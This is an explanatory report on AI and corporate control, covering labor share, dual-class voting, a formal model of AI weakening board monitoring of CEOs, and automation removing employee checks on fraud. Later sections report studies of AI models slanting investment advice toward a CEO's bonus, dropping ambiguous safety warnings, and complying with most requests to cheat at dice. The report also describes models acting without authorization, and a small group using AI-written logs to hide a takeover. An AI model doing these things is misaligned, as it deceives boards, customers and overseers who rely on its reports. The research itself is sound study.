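Bonney and colleagues distinguish firms that build AI into business functions, such as sales or IT, from firms whose workers use it in their own tasks, sometimes without any formal decision by the firm. Firms that had built AI into more functions, or had invested more in running it, were more likely to report job cuts because of AI. After controlling for these factors, the study found no significant link between workers' use of AI in their own tasks and job cuts. These findings are correlations, and only 2% of firms reported any AI-related fall in employment. But they fit the argument about control, since managers decide how to redesign a function, while workers often decide for themselves whether to ask a chatbot for help.

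Managers also affect how workers fare when they do use AI. In Makridis's data, employees who thought their organization had a clear AI strategy were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI several times a week. Only 26% strongly agreed that their employer had communicated such a strategy, up from 15% in 2024. Employees seemed to base these judgments less on official announcements than on whether their managers gave them useful feedback.

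Without a clear AI strategy at work, frequent AI users reported more burnout than non-users, by 0.115 standard deviations, and were no more engaged in their work. With a clear strategy, the difference in burnout fell to about 0.04 and engagement was about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Part of this pattern may arise because people who enjoy AI pay more attention to what their employer says about it. When Makridis followed the same people over time, the extra engagement associated with a clear strategy fell from 0.21 to 0.06 standard deviations.

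Middle managers can also hold AI back. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of 2,000 US and UK managers one of three two-minute videos. One summarized evidence that AI raises productivity, another summarized evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. Managers who watched the displacement video were 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations less willing to adopt AI or argue for it than those who watched the neutral video, and about two thirds of them scored below the neutral group's average. The productivity video had no significant average effect, probably because most managers already believed that AI raises productivity.

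Managers who saw the displacement video cut their plans for AI, but they also lowered their staffing plans by 0.2 standard deviations, which doesn't fit a simple wish to protect their teams. Merritt and colleagues could not explain the drop in staffing plans, though they think managers may have preferred to change nothing. The experiment measured intentions just after the video, and a manager whose chief executive has announced an AI program may have little choice about adopting it.

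Still, this does limit executives' control. Merritt and colleagues cite a study of soccer-ball factories in Pakistan, where workers misled the owners about a technology that would have saved money, and few factories adopted it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the owners had formal authority over the technology, while the workers had some real authority because they knew how well it worked. Centralizing decisions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. According to early results in the Bennett School's *More than just plug and play* (2026), UK companies with several sites were less likely to adopt AI if they centralized decisions about product development.

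When managers choose whom AI could replace, they consider the work more than the worker's rank. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), an experiment with 1,435 managers at German firms, found that junior status alone did not decide whether they considered a worker replaceable. They wanted more human oversight when tasks were more complex. Asked separately about the next two years, the managers expected AI to reduce their hiring of both juniors and experienced staff, so juniors may not be the only ones affected for long.

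### How automation changes labor's share of income

The labor share is the part of total income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Suppose a firm sells $100 of goods and pays $60 in wages, then replaces $20 of that work with software that costs $8. If its prices stay the same, wages fall from 60% to 40% of sales, the software company gets $8, and the firm's owners gain $12. If competitors force the firm to pass the $12 on to customers through lower prices, its sales fall to $88 and wages make up about 45% of them. The labor share falls in both cases, although the owners gain nothing in the second. For the economy as a whole, the fall is smaller if displaced workers find other jobs or firms create new tasks for them.

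The effect also depends on which firms automate. An economist at London Business School argues in the school's *AI's impact depends on which firms adopt it* that automation at the most advanced firms lowers labor's share, while automation at firms that lag behind can raise it. The least productive firms set the wage floor for their industry. When they improve and can pay more, better firms also have to raise wages to keep their staff.

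Suppose two firms have the same number of workers. Each worker produces $200 a day at the leading firm and $100 at the lagging one. The lagging firm pays its workers 80% of what they produce, or $80 a day, and the leading firm matches that wage. Labor then gets $160 of every $300, or 53%. If the leading firm automates and its output per worker rises to $250, wages stay at $80 and labor's share drops to 46%. If the lagging firm instead narrows the gap by raising its output per worker to $125, it can pay $100, the leading firm has to match that wage, and labor's share rises to 62%.

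The reversal depends on the lagging firm continuing to pay out 80% to workers. If automation lets it pay only 64%, the wage stays at $80 and labor's overall share falls to 49%. Wide diffusion therefore helps workers only if firms still have to compete for them. It would do little for wages if AI could do nearly all of their work.

AI has spread unevenly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50% to 60%. In retail it was around 14%, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Chatterji and colleagues found that US public companies with ChatGPT Enterprise were larger and more valuable than others, and spent more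 on research. By December 2026, Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* put the share of all US businesses using AI at a quarter.

This pattern looks more like the case that favors owners. But a small firm can rent much the same AI as a large one, though it could never have afforded the same robots. Firms that have fallen behind may therefore catch up faster than they did in earlier waves of automation.

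### How much of the falling labor share is due to AI

US employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. In December, the International Business Times reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI cannot explain most of the decline since 1970. In the national accounts, the share had already fallen from about 58% that year to about 52% by 2022, when ChatGPT was released. It has fallen roughly two percentage points since then, and other things besides AI also changed in that time.

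The direct effect of jobs lost to AI is probably much smaller than two points. Suppose the 2% of firms that reported AI-related job cuts employ as many as 5% of workers, and that each cut its payroll by a tenth. Total pay would fall by 0.5%, or about a quarter of a percentage point of national income. The firms reported these cuts in the winter of 2025–26, so later cuts could have increased the effect. Firms may also have hired fewer people because of AI without counting that as a cut.

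AI can lower the labor share without replacing anyone. When companies spend heavily on data centers, the chipmakers' profits and the depreciation of the chips both count as income, so pay makes up a smaller part of a larger total. The other 50.4% includes rent, interest, certain taxes, the income of the self-employed and the depreciation of equipment, so not all of it goes to shareholders. None of the studies cited here isolates AI's contribution, so two points should be treated as a rough ceiling rather than an estimate.

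### Who owns the shares

Any income that moves from wages to profits goes to a fairly small group. In the Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts for mid-2025, the richest 1% held about half of all corporate shares and mutual funds owned by US households, the richest 10% held about 87%, and the poorer half held about 1%. These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which are more widely owned.

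Most households that own shares depend far more on their wages than on those shares. An employee might earn $60,000 a year and own $20,000 in shares, with her portion of the companies' profits coming to $1,000 a year. If AI cut her pay by 2% and raised those profits by 10%, she would lose $1,200 and gain $100. She would need $240,000 in shares to break even. An executive paid largely in shares could easily gain from the same changes, while a middle manager with a small holding would probably lose.

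### Income without control

Owning shares brings income, but scattered shareholders have little say over how a company uses AI. Many hold their shares through funds whose managers usually vote on their behalf. Shareholders who dislike a company's plans can sell, but they can't make it automate executives' work before call-center work.

Some founders have both income and control. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has two classes of shares with the same claim on profits. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each. Class B shares carry ten, and Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive, owns nearly all of them. In early 2025, there were about 2.19 billion class A and 343 million class B shares. Counting all class B shares as his, Zuckerberg's part of the profits was

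343 / (2,190 + 343) = 13.5%,

and his part of the votes was

3,430 / (2,190 + 3,430) = 61%.

If AI raised Meta's profits by $10 billion, shareholders other than Mark Zuckerberg would be entitled to about $8.65 billion of the gain. But if they all voted for a different use of AI, or a different board, Zuckerberg would outvote them by 61% to 39%. He could sell more than 100 million of his shares and still hold a majority of the votes. A founder whose shares carry ten votes each, when all other shares carry one, needs only about 9.1% of the company to outvote everyone else.

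The extra votes also let Zuckerberg control the company while bearing only a small part of the loss from a mistake. If he spent $10 billion on an AI project that failed, about $1.35 billion of the loss would be his. A founder who held 61% of the votes by owning 61% of the shares would lose $6.1 billion. A founder whom shareholders can't remove may be freer to invest for the long term, but the other shareholders have to rely on his judgment.

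Outside shareholders have some influence over founders. In October 2022, after Meta's share price had collapsed, the investment firm Altimeter published an open letter asking the company to cut staff and spend less on the metaverse, its virtual-reality project. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs a few weeks later but continued to spend billions on virtual reality. A low share price reduces a founder's wealth and makes it harder to pay staff in shares, so Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, had reason to listen, but he decided which part of the advice to take.

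Meta's employees have even less influence. As an example of control over deployment, Keum and Wang mention executives who direct employees to train the AI agents meant to replace them, and cite a May 2026 New York Times article about Meta. Such an employee may own some class A shares, which carry one vote each, and so gain a little if the agents succeed, but she has no vote on whether to train her replacement.

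## How AI changes a board's hold on the chief executive

In a company without a controlling founder, the board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. To use that power well, directors need to know how well she does her job, but much of what they know comes from her. According to Cutter Consortium's *How AI could reshape boardroom*, management usually presents information at scheduled meetings, directors ask questions, and on some matters the board pays a consultant, banker or auditor for an outside view. Still, many boards have known far too little about the risks their executives were taking. If the chief executive turns to AI for advice she used to get from directors, they may learn even less.

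### Advising and monitoring

A board monitors the chief executive and replaces her if somebody else would do better. It also advises her. Directors have often run companies themselves, so an executive considering an acquisition can ask them whether the price makes sense and what might go wrong.

A board's two jobs, advising the chief executive and judging her, conflict because directors can treat a request for advice as evidence about her ability. An executive who admits that she cannot value an acquisition target may get good advice, but directors may conclude that a better executive would not have needed it. If she expects this, she has reason to keep quiet, and the company loses the advice. Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira argued in 2007 that shareholders can therefore gain from a "friendly" board, which does not always use what she tells it against her. Aghion and Tirole similarly argued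 that subordinates show more initiative when their boss interferes less.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) adds AI to this conflict. An executive could always get advice from outside the board, but banks and consultancies charge fees that others in the company can see. She can ask an AI privately and at almost no cost.

### What a request for help reveals

The model has two periods. In each, the chief executive can put in effort to find a deal, such as an acquisition, which she then has to assess. The deal has difficulty x and she has knowledge z, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Nobody can observe either. She can assess the deal correctly if x ≤ z, which happens half the time. She finds out whether she can, but the board does not.

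If the chief executive can't assess a deal herself, she may ask the board. The directors know enough to assess any deal, but helping her takes time away from their routine compliance work. With probability η, that lost time costs the firm as much as the deal is worth, so the board's success rate is 1 − η. The executive gets a bonus w if the firm succeeds.

An executive who can assess the deal herself never asks for help, because she is certain to succeed alone. If she does ask, the board infers that the deal was too hard for her. She then has only a 1/3 chance of being able to assess the next deal, compared with 1/2 for a new hire and 2/3 for an executive who did not need help. A board that is free to act therefore replaces any executive who asks for help.

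Monitoring intensity, π, is the probability that the board is free to dismiss the chief executive. With probability 1 − π, the directors are too close to her to do so. The owners set π in advance by choosing how independent the directors are. If she loses the post, she also loses a private benefit, B, which is everything she values about the job besides pay.

If she can't assess a deal, asking the board is worth

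(1 − η)w + (1 − π)B

to her. If she keeps quiet, she earns no bonus but keeps her post, which is worth B. Her second-period bonus drops out because it only just pays for her effort. She therefore asks if

π ≤ (1 − η)w/B.

Suppose a correctly assessed deal is worth $100 million and the board assesses deals correctly 70% of the time (η = 0.3). The chief executive's bonus is $2 million, and she values her post at $4 million. The board's help is then worth $1.4 million to her in expected bonus. She asks for help as long as the chance of dismissal is at most 35%, since 35% of $4 million is also $1.4 million.

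### An adviser the board cannot see

In this model, AI can act as a coworker, assessing deals by itself. The number κ is the probability that it can assess a deal the executive cannot. An AI with κ = 0.5 could assess about 71% of all deals but only half of those the executive cannot assess, because those are harder on average.

Her alternative to asking the board is now worth κw + B instead of B. She may earn the bonus with the AI's help, and she keeps her post because the directors don't know she needed any. The condition for asking the board becomes

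π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/B.

With κ = 0.5 and the same bonus, the ceiling on monitoring intensity falls from 35% to 10%. The AI alone would bring the chief executive $1 million in expected bonus, so the board's better advice adds only $400,000. That gain is worth at most a 10% risk of losing something she values at $4 million.

If the owners kept monitoring intensity at 35%, the chief executive would do better to ask the AI for advice and say nothing to the board, as long as directors took her silence as a sign of strength. The firm would then get the AI's advice, which is right half the time, instead of the directors', which is right 70% of the time, and the board would not find out that she had needed help. To avoid this, the owners appoint a friendlier board, and the executive asks the directors because their advice is better. The AI's availability therefore weakens the board even though she never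 uses the AI as a coworker.

### Friendlier boards and lower pay

The bonus does not stay at $2 million, because it also has to make looking for deals worthwhile. If the search costs her effort worth c, she will do it if

½w + ½[(1 − η)w − πB] ≥ c.

Half the time she can assess the deal and earns w. The other half, she asks the board, which brings a smaller expected bonus and a risk of dismissal. When a friendlier board reduces that risk, a smaller bonus is enough to keep her searching. If both conditions only just hold, the bonus is

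w = 2c/(1 + κ).

With c = $1 million, the bonus falls from $2 million without AI to $1.33 million at κ = 0.5. The smaller bonus gives the executive less reason to ask for help, so the ceiling falls again, from 10% to about 7%. An executive who cannot assess her first deal becomes more entrenched. Her chance of keeping her post rises from 65% to 93%, even though a new hire would do better on average.

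AI can also act as a tool that makes the executive herself better at assessing deals. She then succeeds if x ≤ αz, where α is at least 1. With α = 1.5, she can assess two thirds of deals instead of half. Searching pays off more often, so the firm can offer a smaller bonus, but this again weakens her reason to ask for help and requires a friendlier board. With the same figures as before, the model gives these results:

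| AI | First-period bonus | Monitoring intensity | Owners' expected profit over two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | 35% | $168.2 million |
| Coworker (κ = 0.5) | $1.3 million | 7% | $168.0 million |
| Tool (α = 1.5) | $1.5 million | 26% | $178.5 million |
| Both | $1.2 million | 6% | $178.1 million |

Ferreira and Li prove that an AI coworker lowers the firm's value and an AI tool raises it, for any values in the range they study. In this example, the loss from the coworker is tiny. The firm forgoes about $710,000 because it replaces fewer weak executives, but saves about $570,000 in bonuses, for a net loss of about $140,000. The gain from the tool is more than seventy times as large. The figures are illustrative and don't show how large either effect would be in a real company. They do show that a big change in who can dismiss whom may barely affect profits, so owners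 who watch only profits could easily miss it.

In this example, replacing a weak executive gains the owners $5 million on average, and she loses $4 million. The owners have to compensate her for the risk of that loss through her pay, so they monitor only because their gain is larger. If the gain were below $4 million, they would choose a board that never dismisses her. If it were above about $9.7 million, then without AI they would pay a larger bonus and always monitor.

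The executive gains nothing overall, because the lower pay exactly cancels out the greater security. This result depends on the firm making her a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A chief executive with allies on the board could probably keep both the security and the pay. Even in the model, she can have more power without being better off, because she accepts a smaller bonus in return for a firmer hold on her post.

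The prediction can change if AI finds deals as well as assessing them. When AI finds only a few, the firm has to pay the executive a larger bonus to keep her searching too, and this allows the board to be stricter. Once AI finds most deals, the firm stops paying her a bonus to search, and the board stops monitoring her.

### Why directors' own AI may not be enough

Directors can use AI too. If it raises the board's success rate, the executive has more reason to ask, and the owners can choose a stricter board. But her own AI both competes with the board's advice and lowers her bonus, while the board's AI only improves the advice. If AI acts purely as a coworker for the executive, restoring the old monitoring intensity requires the board's success rate to rise by

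(2 − η)κ.

With η = 0.3, the board's success rate has to rise by 1.7 percentage points for each point of κ to keep monitoring intensity at its old level. If AI solves 10% of the executive's hard problems (κ = 10%), the board's success rate has to rise from 70% to 87%. Above κ of about 18%, it would have to exceed 100%, so no improvement in the board's advice could restore the old level. Even if AI improved both advisers by 20 points, monitoring intensity would fall from 35% to 29%.

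Ferreira doubts that AI will favor directors that strongly. In a post for ECGI, a non-profit network for corporate governance research, he points out that chief executives use AI daily, while most independent directors work part-time. Directors in focus groups described in Board Agenda's *How forward thinking boards are using AI* (2025) also feared that using AI would expose sensitive company data, although the article calls this risk manageable with the access controls and training that companies already use.

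AI might instead help directors find out about a deal without the executive's help, for example by processing market information. Ferreira and Li find that this would not change monitoring intensity. In their model, if the directors discover a deal she can't assess, they help her with it and are just as likely to dismiss her as if she had asked for help. She is therefore no worse off if they discover the deal than if she asks, so the possibility of discovery gives her no extra reason to ask.

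That result seems too strong for real boards, which might treat an executive who hid a problem more harshly than one who reported it. Ferreira and Li acknowledge that contracts penalizing proven concealment would help, but they assume strategic problems are too complex to write such contracts. *Using AI in the Boardroom* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) warns of a separate risk, that easy access to independent information could tempt boards to take over management's work.

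### How much depends on the assumptions

The argument assumes that the board gives better advice than AI, so 1 − η must exceed κ. As κ approaches 1 − η, the ceiling falls to zero. Once κ exceeds 1 − η, AI has passed the autonomy threshold for advice, and the executive does not consult the board however friendly it is. Directors could then no longer get information from her by being friendly and would have to judge her by other means. In the INSEAD exercise on a business case, AI agents already made better decisions than groups of people. One case is weak evidence about real boards, whose members may know the company and its industry well, but the assumption that the board gives better advice is the one that progress in AI threatens most directly.

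The executive must also know when she needs help. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) in which people who had an AI answer available largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered more questions, got them right less often and felt much more confident. An executive affected this way would see no reason to ask the board for help, so making the board friendlier would not change her behavior.

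The timing matters as well. In the model, the board decides whether to dismiss her before it knows how the deal turned out. That is realistic for an acquisition that takes five years to prove itself, but less so for a price change that shows up in next month's sales. If the board knew the result first, an executive who relied secretly on AI would be safe only when the AI was right. The model's payoffs would then give

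π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/(κB).

At κ = 0.5 and the original bonus, the ceiling is 20% instead of 10%. Without AI, there would be no ceiling, because a weak executive who kept quiet would always fail, and her failure would reveal that she was weak. Faster results would therefore allow a stricter board, but AI would then be the only reason to have a friendly one. Real results also depend on luck, so directors can seldom infer this much from a single failure.

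A large enough severance payment could remove the need for a friendly board altogether. If dismissal brings the executive a payment s, she loses only B − s, and the ceiling becomes

(1 − η − κ)w/(B − s).

In the example with κ = 0.5 and a $2 million bonus, severance of $3 million would raise the ceiling from 10% to 40%. The April 2026 version of the paper rules out such payments. The August version allows them up to a limit, which Ferreira and Li justify by citing US tax penalties on large payments and proxy advisers, who tell shareholders how to vote. They also show that generous severance could attract "charlatans", who know they can't do the job but would take it for the payoff. AI could make this worse by helping unqualified people sound like experts. Still, many chief executives have contracts that pay them if the company dismisses them without cause. Where these payments are large,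 the model's prediction should be weaker.

The August version also covers an executive who has time to check the AI's answer before deciding whether to go to the board. She tries the AI first and asks the directors only if it fails. She no longer has to choose between the two, and at a bonus of $1.33 million the ceiling is 23% instead of 7%. But the board never hears about the hard problems that AI solved, so some weak executives look strong. Replacing a weak executive also becomes less valuable, because AI makes up for part of her weakness. In this example, the gain from replacing her drops from $5 million to $2.5 million, less than the $4 million she would lose, so the owners would not monitor her.

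### If the board could read the executive's AI logs

Everything so far assumes that she can consult AI in private. A company could end that by keeping a record of her conversations with its AI system and giving directors access. Suppose the record reveals a secret request for help with probability q, too late for the directors to give any advice of their own. Asking the AI then carries a risk of dismissal of qπ, and the condition for asking the board becomes

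π ≤ (1 − η − κ)w/[(1 − q)B].

With κ = 0.5 and a $2 million bonus, the ceiling rises from 10% to 20% if the logs reveal half of such requests. It returns to 35%, the level without AI, if they reveal about 71%. Reading more of the logs cannot raise the ceiling further, because the chief executive can still ask nobody and keep quiet. The case in which directors discover the deal themselves is different, because she then gets their help. Here she risks dismissal and gets only the AI's weaker advice.

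In practice, the logs would be hard to interpret. Strong executives also ask AI to assess deals, if only to check their own reasoning, and their transcripts may look the same as a weak executive's. A board that treated every such request as a sign of weakness would dismiss good executives and discourage the use of AI as a tool, which is where the model's large gains come from. An executive could also keep her requests out of the logs by using a personal account, and would have more reason to do so once she knew directors were reading them.

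A board might do better to require that every major proposal include the AI analysis behind it. If all executives had to attach this analysis, doing so would not make anyone look weak, and directors would see more of how the chief executive reached her decision. She could still leave out AI conversations that went badly, so the rule would work best if someone outside her control kept the records.

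### Better information for a biased executive

In Ferreira and Li's model, the executive may lack competence, but she wants any deal she finds to succeed. *When Corporate AI Adoption Backfires* (Chen and Han, 2026) studies chief executives whose preferences differ from the owners'. As Ferreira and Li summarize the paper, AI gives these executives more detailed and precise information, which gives them more room to make biased decisions. Firms can limit the damage by changing executives' contracts, but this is costly, and adopting AI may reduce profits.

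Giving an executive better information can hurt the owners. Suppose she cares about profit but also enjoys running a larger company, so any acquisition is worth an extra $3 million to her. Half of the available targets would lose the firm $2 million each, and the other half $8 million each. If she can't tell them apart, she buys nothing, because the average loss of $5 million exceeds her private gain. If AI lets her tell them apart, she buys the ones that lose $2 million, because her private gain exceeds that loss, and the owners are worse off than before. If some targets were profitable, the same information would also help her find those, so the overall effect could go either way.

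*Bayesian Persuasion under Bias Management* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about organizations in general. In one of its examples, better data on potential customers may increase mis-selling unless the firm also changes what its salespeople want, through training, incentives and a culture of compliance. For investment decisions, the equivalent measures are investment committees, veto rights and internal controls.

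These remedies conflict with Ferreira and Li's. Owners should loosen their hold on an executive who hides that she needs help, and tighten it on one who uses good information to pursue her own projects. The board may find it hard to tell the two apart, since both bring it a confident proposal and few questions. A friendly board chosen for the first kind of executive would give the second kind more freedom.

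The AI's advice may also favour the chief executive. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested AI models' advice on corporate investment. On average, the models shifted their recommendations when cutting investment would help the chief executive reach a bonus target, despite instructions to the contrary. The shift appeared only when the recommendation could affect the bonus, and it was stronger when the model reported to the chief executive. A model could present such advice as impartial without mentioning the conflict of interest. The experiments covered only investment decisions, but those are the kind on which a board most needs honest advice.

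A related experiment, *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), found that models instructed to pursue profit were more likely to dismiss safety warnings, but only when the warnings were ambiguous. Each trial used a single document in a simplified company. People are also most likely to filter out ambiguous warnings before a board meeting, so the problem would not be new. But if many divisions used the same model with the same instruction, their reports to the board might all leave out the same kind of warning.

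### What is known about AI use at the top

Chief executives seem to use AI more often than other executives, according to an international survey by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) that Ferreira and Li cite. The survey also found that AI adoption by top executives rose by more than 50% in 2025. Korn Ferry's *The CEO's Hidden Helper* mentions a study in which leaders spent up to eight hours a week using AI, learning about it or thinking about it. It also describes a chief executive who used AI to test a deal against unlikely disasters, asked it how shareholders would react, and gained enough confidence to go ahead. This is close to the private consultation in the model, though one anecdote can't show how common it is.

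There is less information about directors. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of 468 people, cited by the online digest State of AI, 79% of board members reported limited or no knowledge of AI. The digest treats that figure as out of date. It also cites a Boston Consulting Group survey from January 2026 in which 72% of chief executives called themselves their company's main decision-maker on AI, nearly double the share a year earlier. These numbers suggest chief executives are ahead of their boards on AI, but none of the surveys compared the two groups on the same question.

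The model predicts a gain or a loss for owners depending on whether chief executives use AI more as a tool or as a coworker, and it is also unclear which they do. In the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 76% of executives saw AI agents more as coworkers than as tools. But Ferreira and Li note that firms most commonly use AI to process data and generate text, which they count as tool uses, and still rarely let AI agents analyze complex business decisions independently.

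The main prediction, that executives' access to AI leads to friendlier boards, fewer dismissals and lower pay, remains untested. Ferreira and Li's paper is theoretical, and surveys of AI use can't test the prediction, because in the model AI changes the board even if the executive never uses it as a coworker. A company that adopts AI everywhere may also become more productive, which could change its board and executive pay for other reasons. A convincing test would need an event that changed chief executives' access to AI but not their staff's, such as a rule against using it for confidential deals. Pay would be the most informative result, because an executive who had simply gained influence over her directors would probably get a raise, whereas Ferreira and Li predict that her pay will fall as her job becomes more secure.

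## What employees and auditors can check, and what is lost when AI replaces staff

If the chief executive tells the board too little, the directors may still hear from her staff. Employees carry out her decisions, so they see things the directors don't, and she can do little without them. Suppose the chief executive of a lender wants to hide $50 million of bad loans until the board has set her bonus. She needs loan officers to mark the loans as healthy, accountants to book them that way, and someone to answer the auditor's questions.

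Any of these people can obstruct the chief executive's plan because she needs them to carry it out, although none of them has a formal right to stop her. A loan officer can refuse to change a file, and an accountant can argue that the plan is illegal and likely to be discovered. If either resigns, the firm loses their experience and colleagues wonder why they left. Because they do the work, they also know about the plan and can report it to the directors or a regulator, or leak it to a newspaper.

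### How automation removes these checks

The lender can lose all these checks without anyone intending it. Suppose it buys software to classify loans because the software is cheaper and makes fewer mistakes. The chief executive used to need dozens of people to change files to hide the bad loans, but now she needs only one person to change a setting. A loan officer's resignation also matters less, because the firm has codified much of what she knows. The remaining staff have fewer occasions to argue, and find it harder to dispute the output of a system they did not build. If they see only summary figures, they no longer know which loans are bad, so the lender can lose this check even if it cuts no jobs.

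With fewer people in the know, a report also becomes less likely. If each of n people would report a fraud with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this is 87% for 40 people, 23% for five and 10% for two. Real colleagues influence each other, so one complaint may encourage more, or a whole department may keep quiet.

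Many frauds come to light because employees report them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in *Occupational Fraud 2024* that tips uncovered 43% of the cases it studied, and about half of those tips came from employees. External audits uncovered 3%. Most of the cases involved people stealing from their employer, so the figures are a weaker guide to wrongdoing that executives order.

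A firm can end up with less scrutiny even if nobody intends it. Keeping 35 extra people at $100,000 each would cost the lender $3.5 million a year, and the frauds they deter don't appear in the accounts as a benefit. A competitor that automates the work can offer cheaper loans. Firms that adopt generative AI have so far cut junior jobs mostly by hiring less, so few people leave with a grievance that might prompt them to talk.

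### OpenAI in November 2023

Staff can be powerful enough to reverse a board's decision. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, so investors could not vote the directors out. Four of the six directors supported the dismissal. The other two were Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who resigned the same day.

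Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Within five days of the dismissal, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

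In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority over the post and the staff had real authority, because the company was worth little without them. But the staff did not necessarily know better than the board. The board had given few reasons for its decision, so most employees could not judge whether it was right. They also had money at stake in a planned sale of employee stock that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

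The threat worked because replacing 700 specialists would have taken too long. If AI could have done the work of 600 of them, OpenAI would have lost about 13% of its workforce's output instead of 91%, and the directors might have stood firm. Automation would have strengthened the board against a popular chief executive in this case, but at a company whose chief executive already controls the board, it would reduce her need to satisfy employees, one of the few groups that can still constrain her. Employees' leverage also depends on having somewhere else to work, so they would have less leverage if Microsoft could automate the same jobs.

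### When AI companies automate their own research

Losing these checks could matter most at companies that use AI to develop AI. As software takes over research and engineering, fewer people know how the next model works or have a say in it. Executives and senior research directors would probably be among the last people involved, along with the officials who oversee them closely. A company could reach this point for ordinary business reasons, because people cost more than software and may slow the work down.

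A leader might want a model to secretly favor him when it advises customers or governments. Today, dozens or even hundreds of people might be able to notice this before a major release, and several might notice even a small change. If he and a few AI agents did all the work, perhaps nobody would notice. A well-meaning leader could also push through a disastrous plan because no one was left to talk him out of it.

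An outsider could take control of such a leader's company by bribing, threatening or replacing one person instead of winning over a whole staff. The people who first gain from concentration may therefore not keep what they gain. If AI also writes the activity logs, incident reports and press statements, directors and regulators might not notice a takeover, because they may learn only what the leadership has set the AI to report.

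Large projects have always needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, an analysis by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. With an AI workforce, a small group could carry out a large project without having to persuade staff that it is acceptable.

Employees of AI companies act as a check today. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that two senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly backed some of his claims. *Anthropic researcher resigns with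 warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse), his resignation was also a main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that senators were negotiating.

Staff had less effect on what the companies did. Nolan reported that, partly because of such concerns, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization. Yet OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on August 28, a month after the letter. Public warnings can inform voters and lawmakers even when they don't change an executive's mind, but someone has to know enough to give them.

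Automation may not reduce the number of people involved at first. If AI makes each researcher more productive, it may be worth hiring more of them. In other industries, employment has sometimes grown this way before dropping sharply once machines could do most of the work. The growth phase could be short in AI research, because returns diminish quickly as a project adds researchers, and AI could soon be a cheaper substitute.

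Companies could also use the savings from automation to employ more people in oversight, or have AI agents audit decisions and report problems. Whether AI auditors would help depends on how far people can trust them. Leaders may decide against automating everything if they realize that a company without staff is easier for someone else to seize.

### Asking people and machines to cheat

Delegating work to a machine removes a person who might refuse, and can also make it easier to ask for something dishonest. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both effects with dice. Participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports would earn 35 cents on average, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

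In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Depending on their group, those who used the machine told it what to report for each number, chose example data to train it on, or set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | 95% |
| Explicit rules for a machine | About 75% |
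| Example data for a machine | About 50% |
| A goal for a machine, set on a dial | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating easier because people never have to state what they want. Turning the dial one notch away from full accuracy counted as partial cheating, so the other 85% may include people who hardly meant to cheat. Still, an executive who sets an AI system a profit target is in much the same position as the people with the dial, because she can benefit from misleading sales calls without asking anyone to make them.

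The third study compared human and machine agents. 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, and 975 others acted as human agents, with a financial incentive to follow them. The writers reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some dishonesty. There was no clear sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

About half of the human agents refused requests for full cheating. Köbis and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of such requests, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 98%. The difference remained when people received the instructions written for machines and vice versa.

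Differences in compliance compound when a plan needs several agents. If each of five people independently has a 50% chance of complying, all five comply only about 3% of the time. Five AI agents that each independently comply 98% of the time would all comply about 90% of the time. Real employees may refuse less often than these participants, who gave up only a small payment and did not risk their careers. But they may refuse more often when the harm is greater than that of misreporting a die roll.

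Warnings reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. The researchers tried three messages: a general reminder about honesty, a reminder that misreporting die rolls is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting. They placed each one in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. The ban at the end of the request worked best, but it is also the least practical, because a company would need to know in advance which kind of cheating to forbid in every task.

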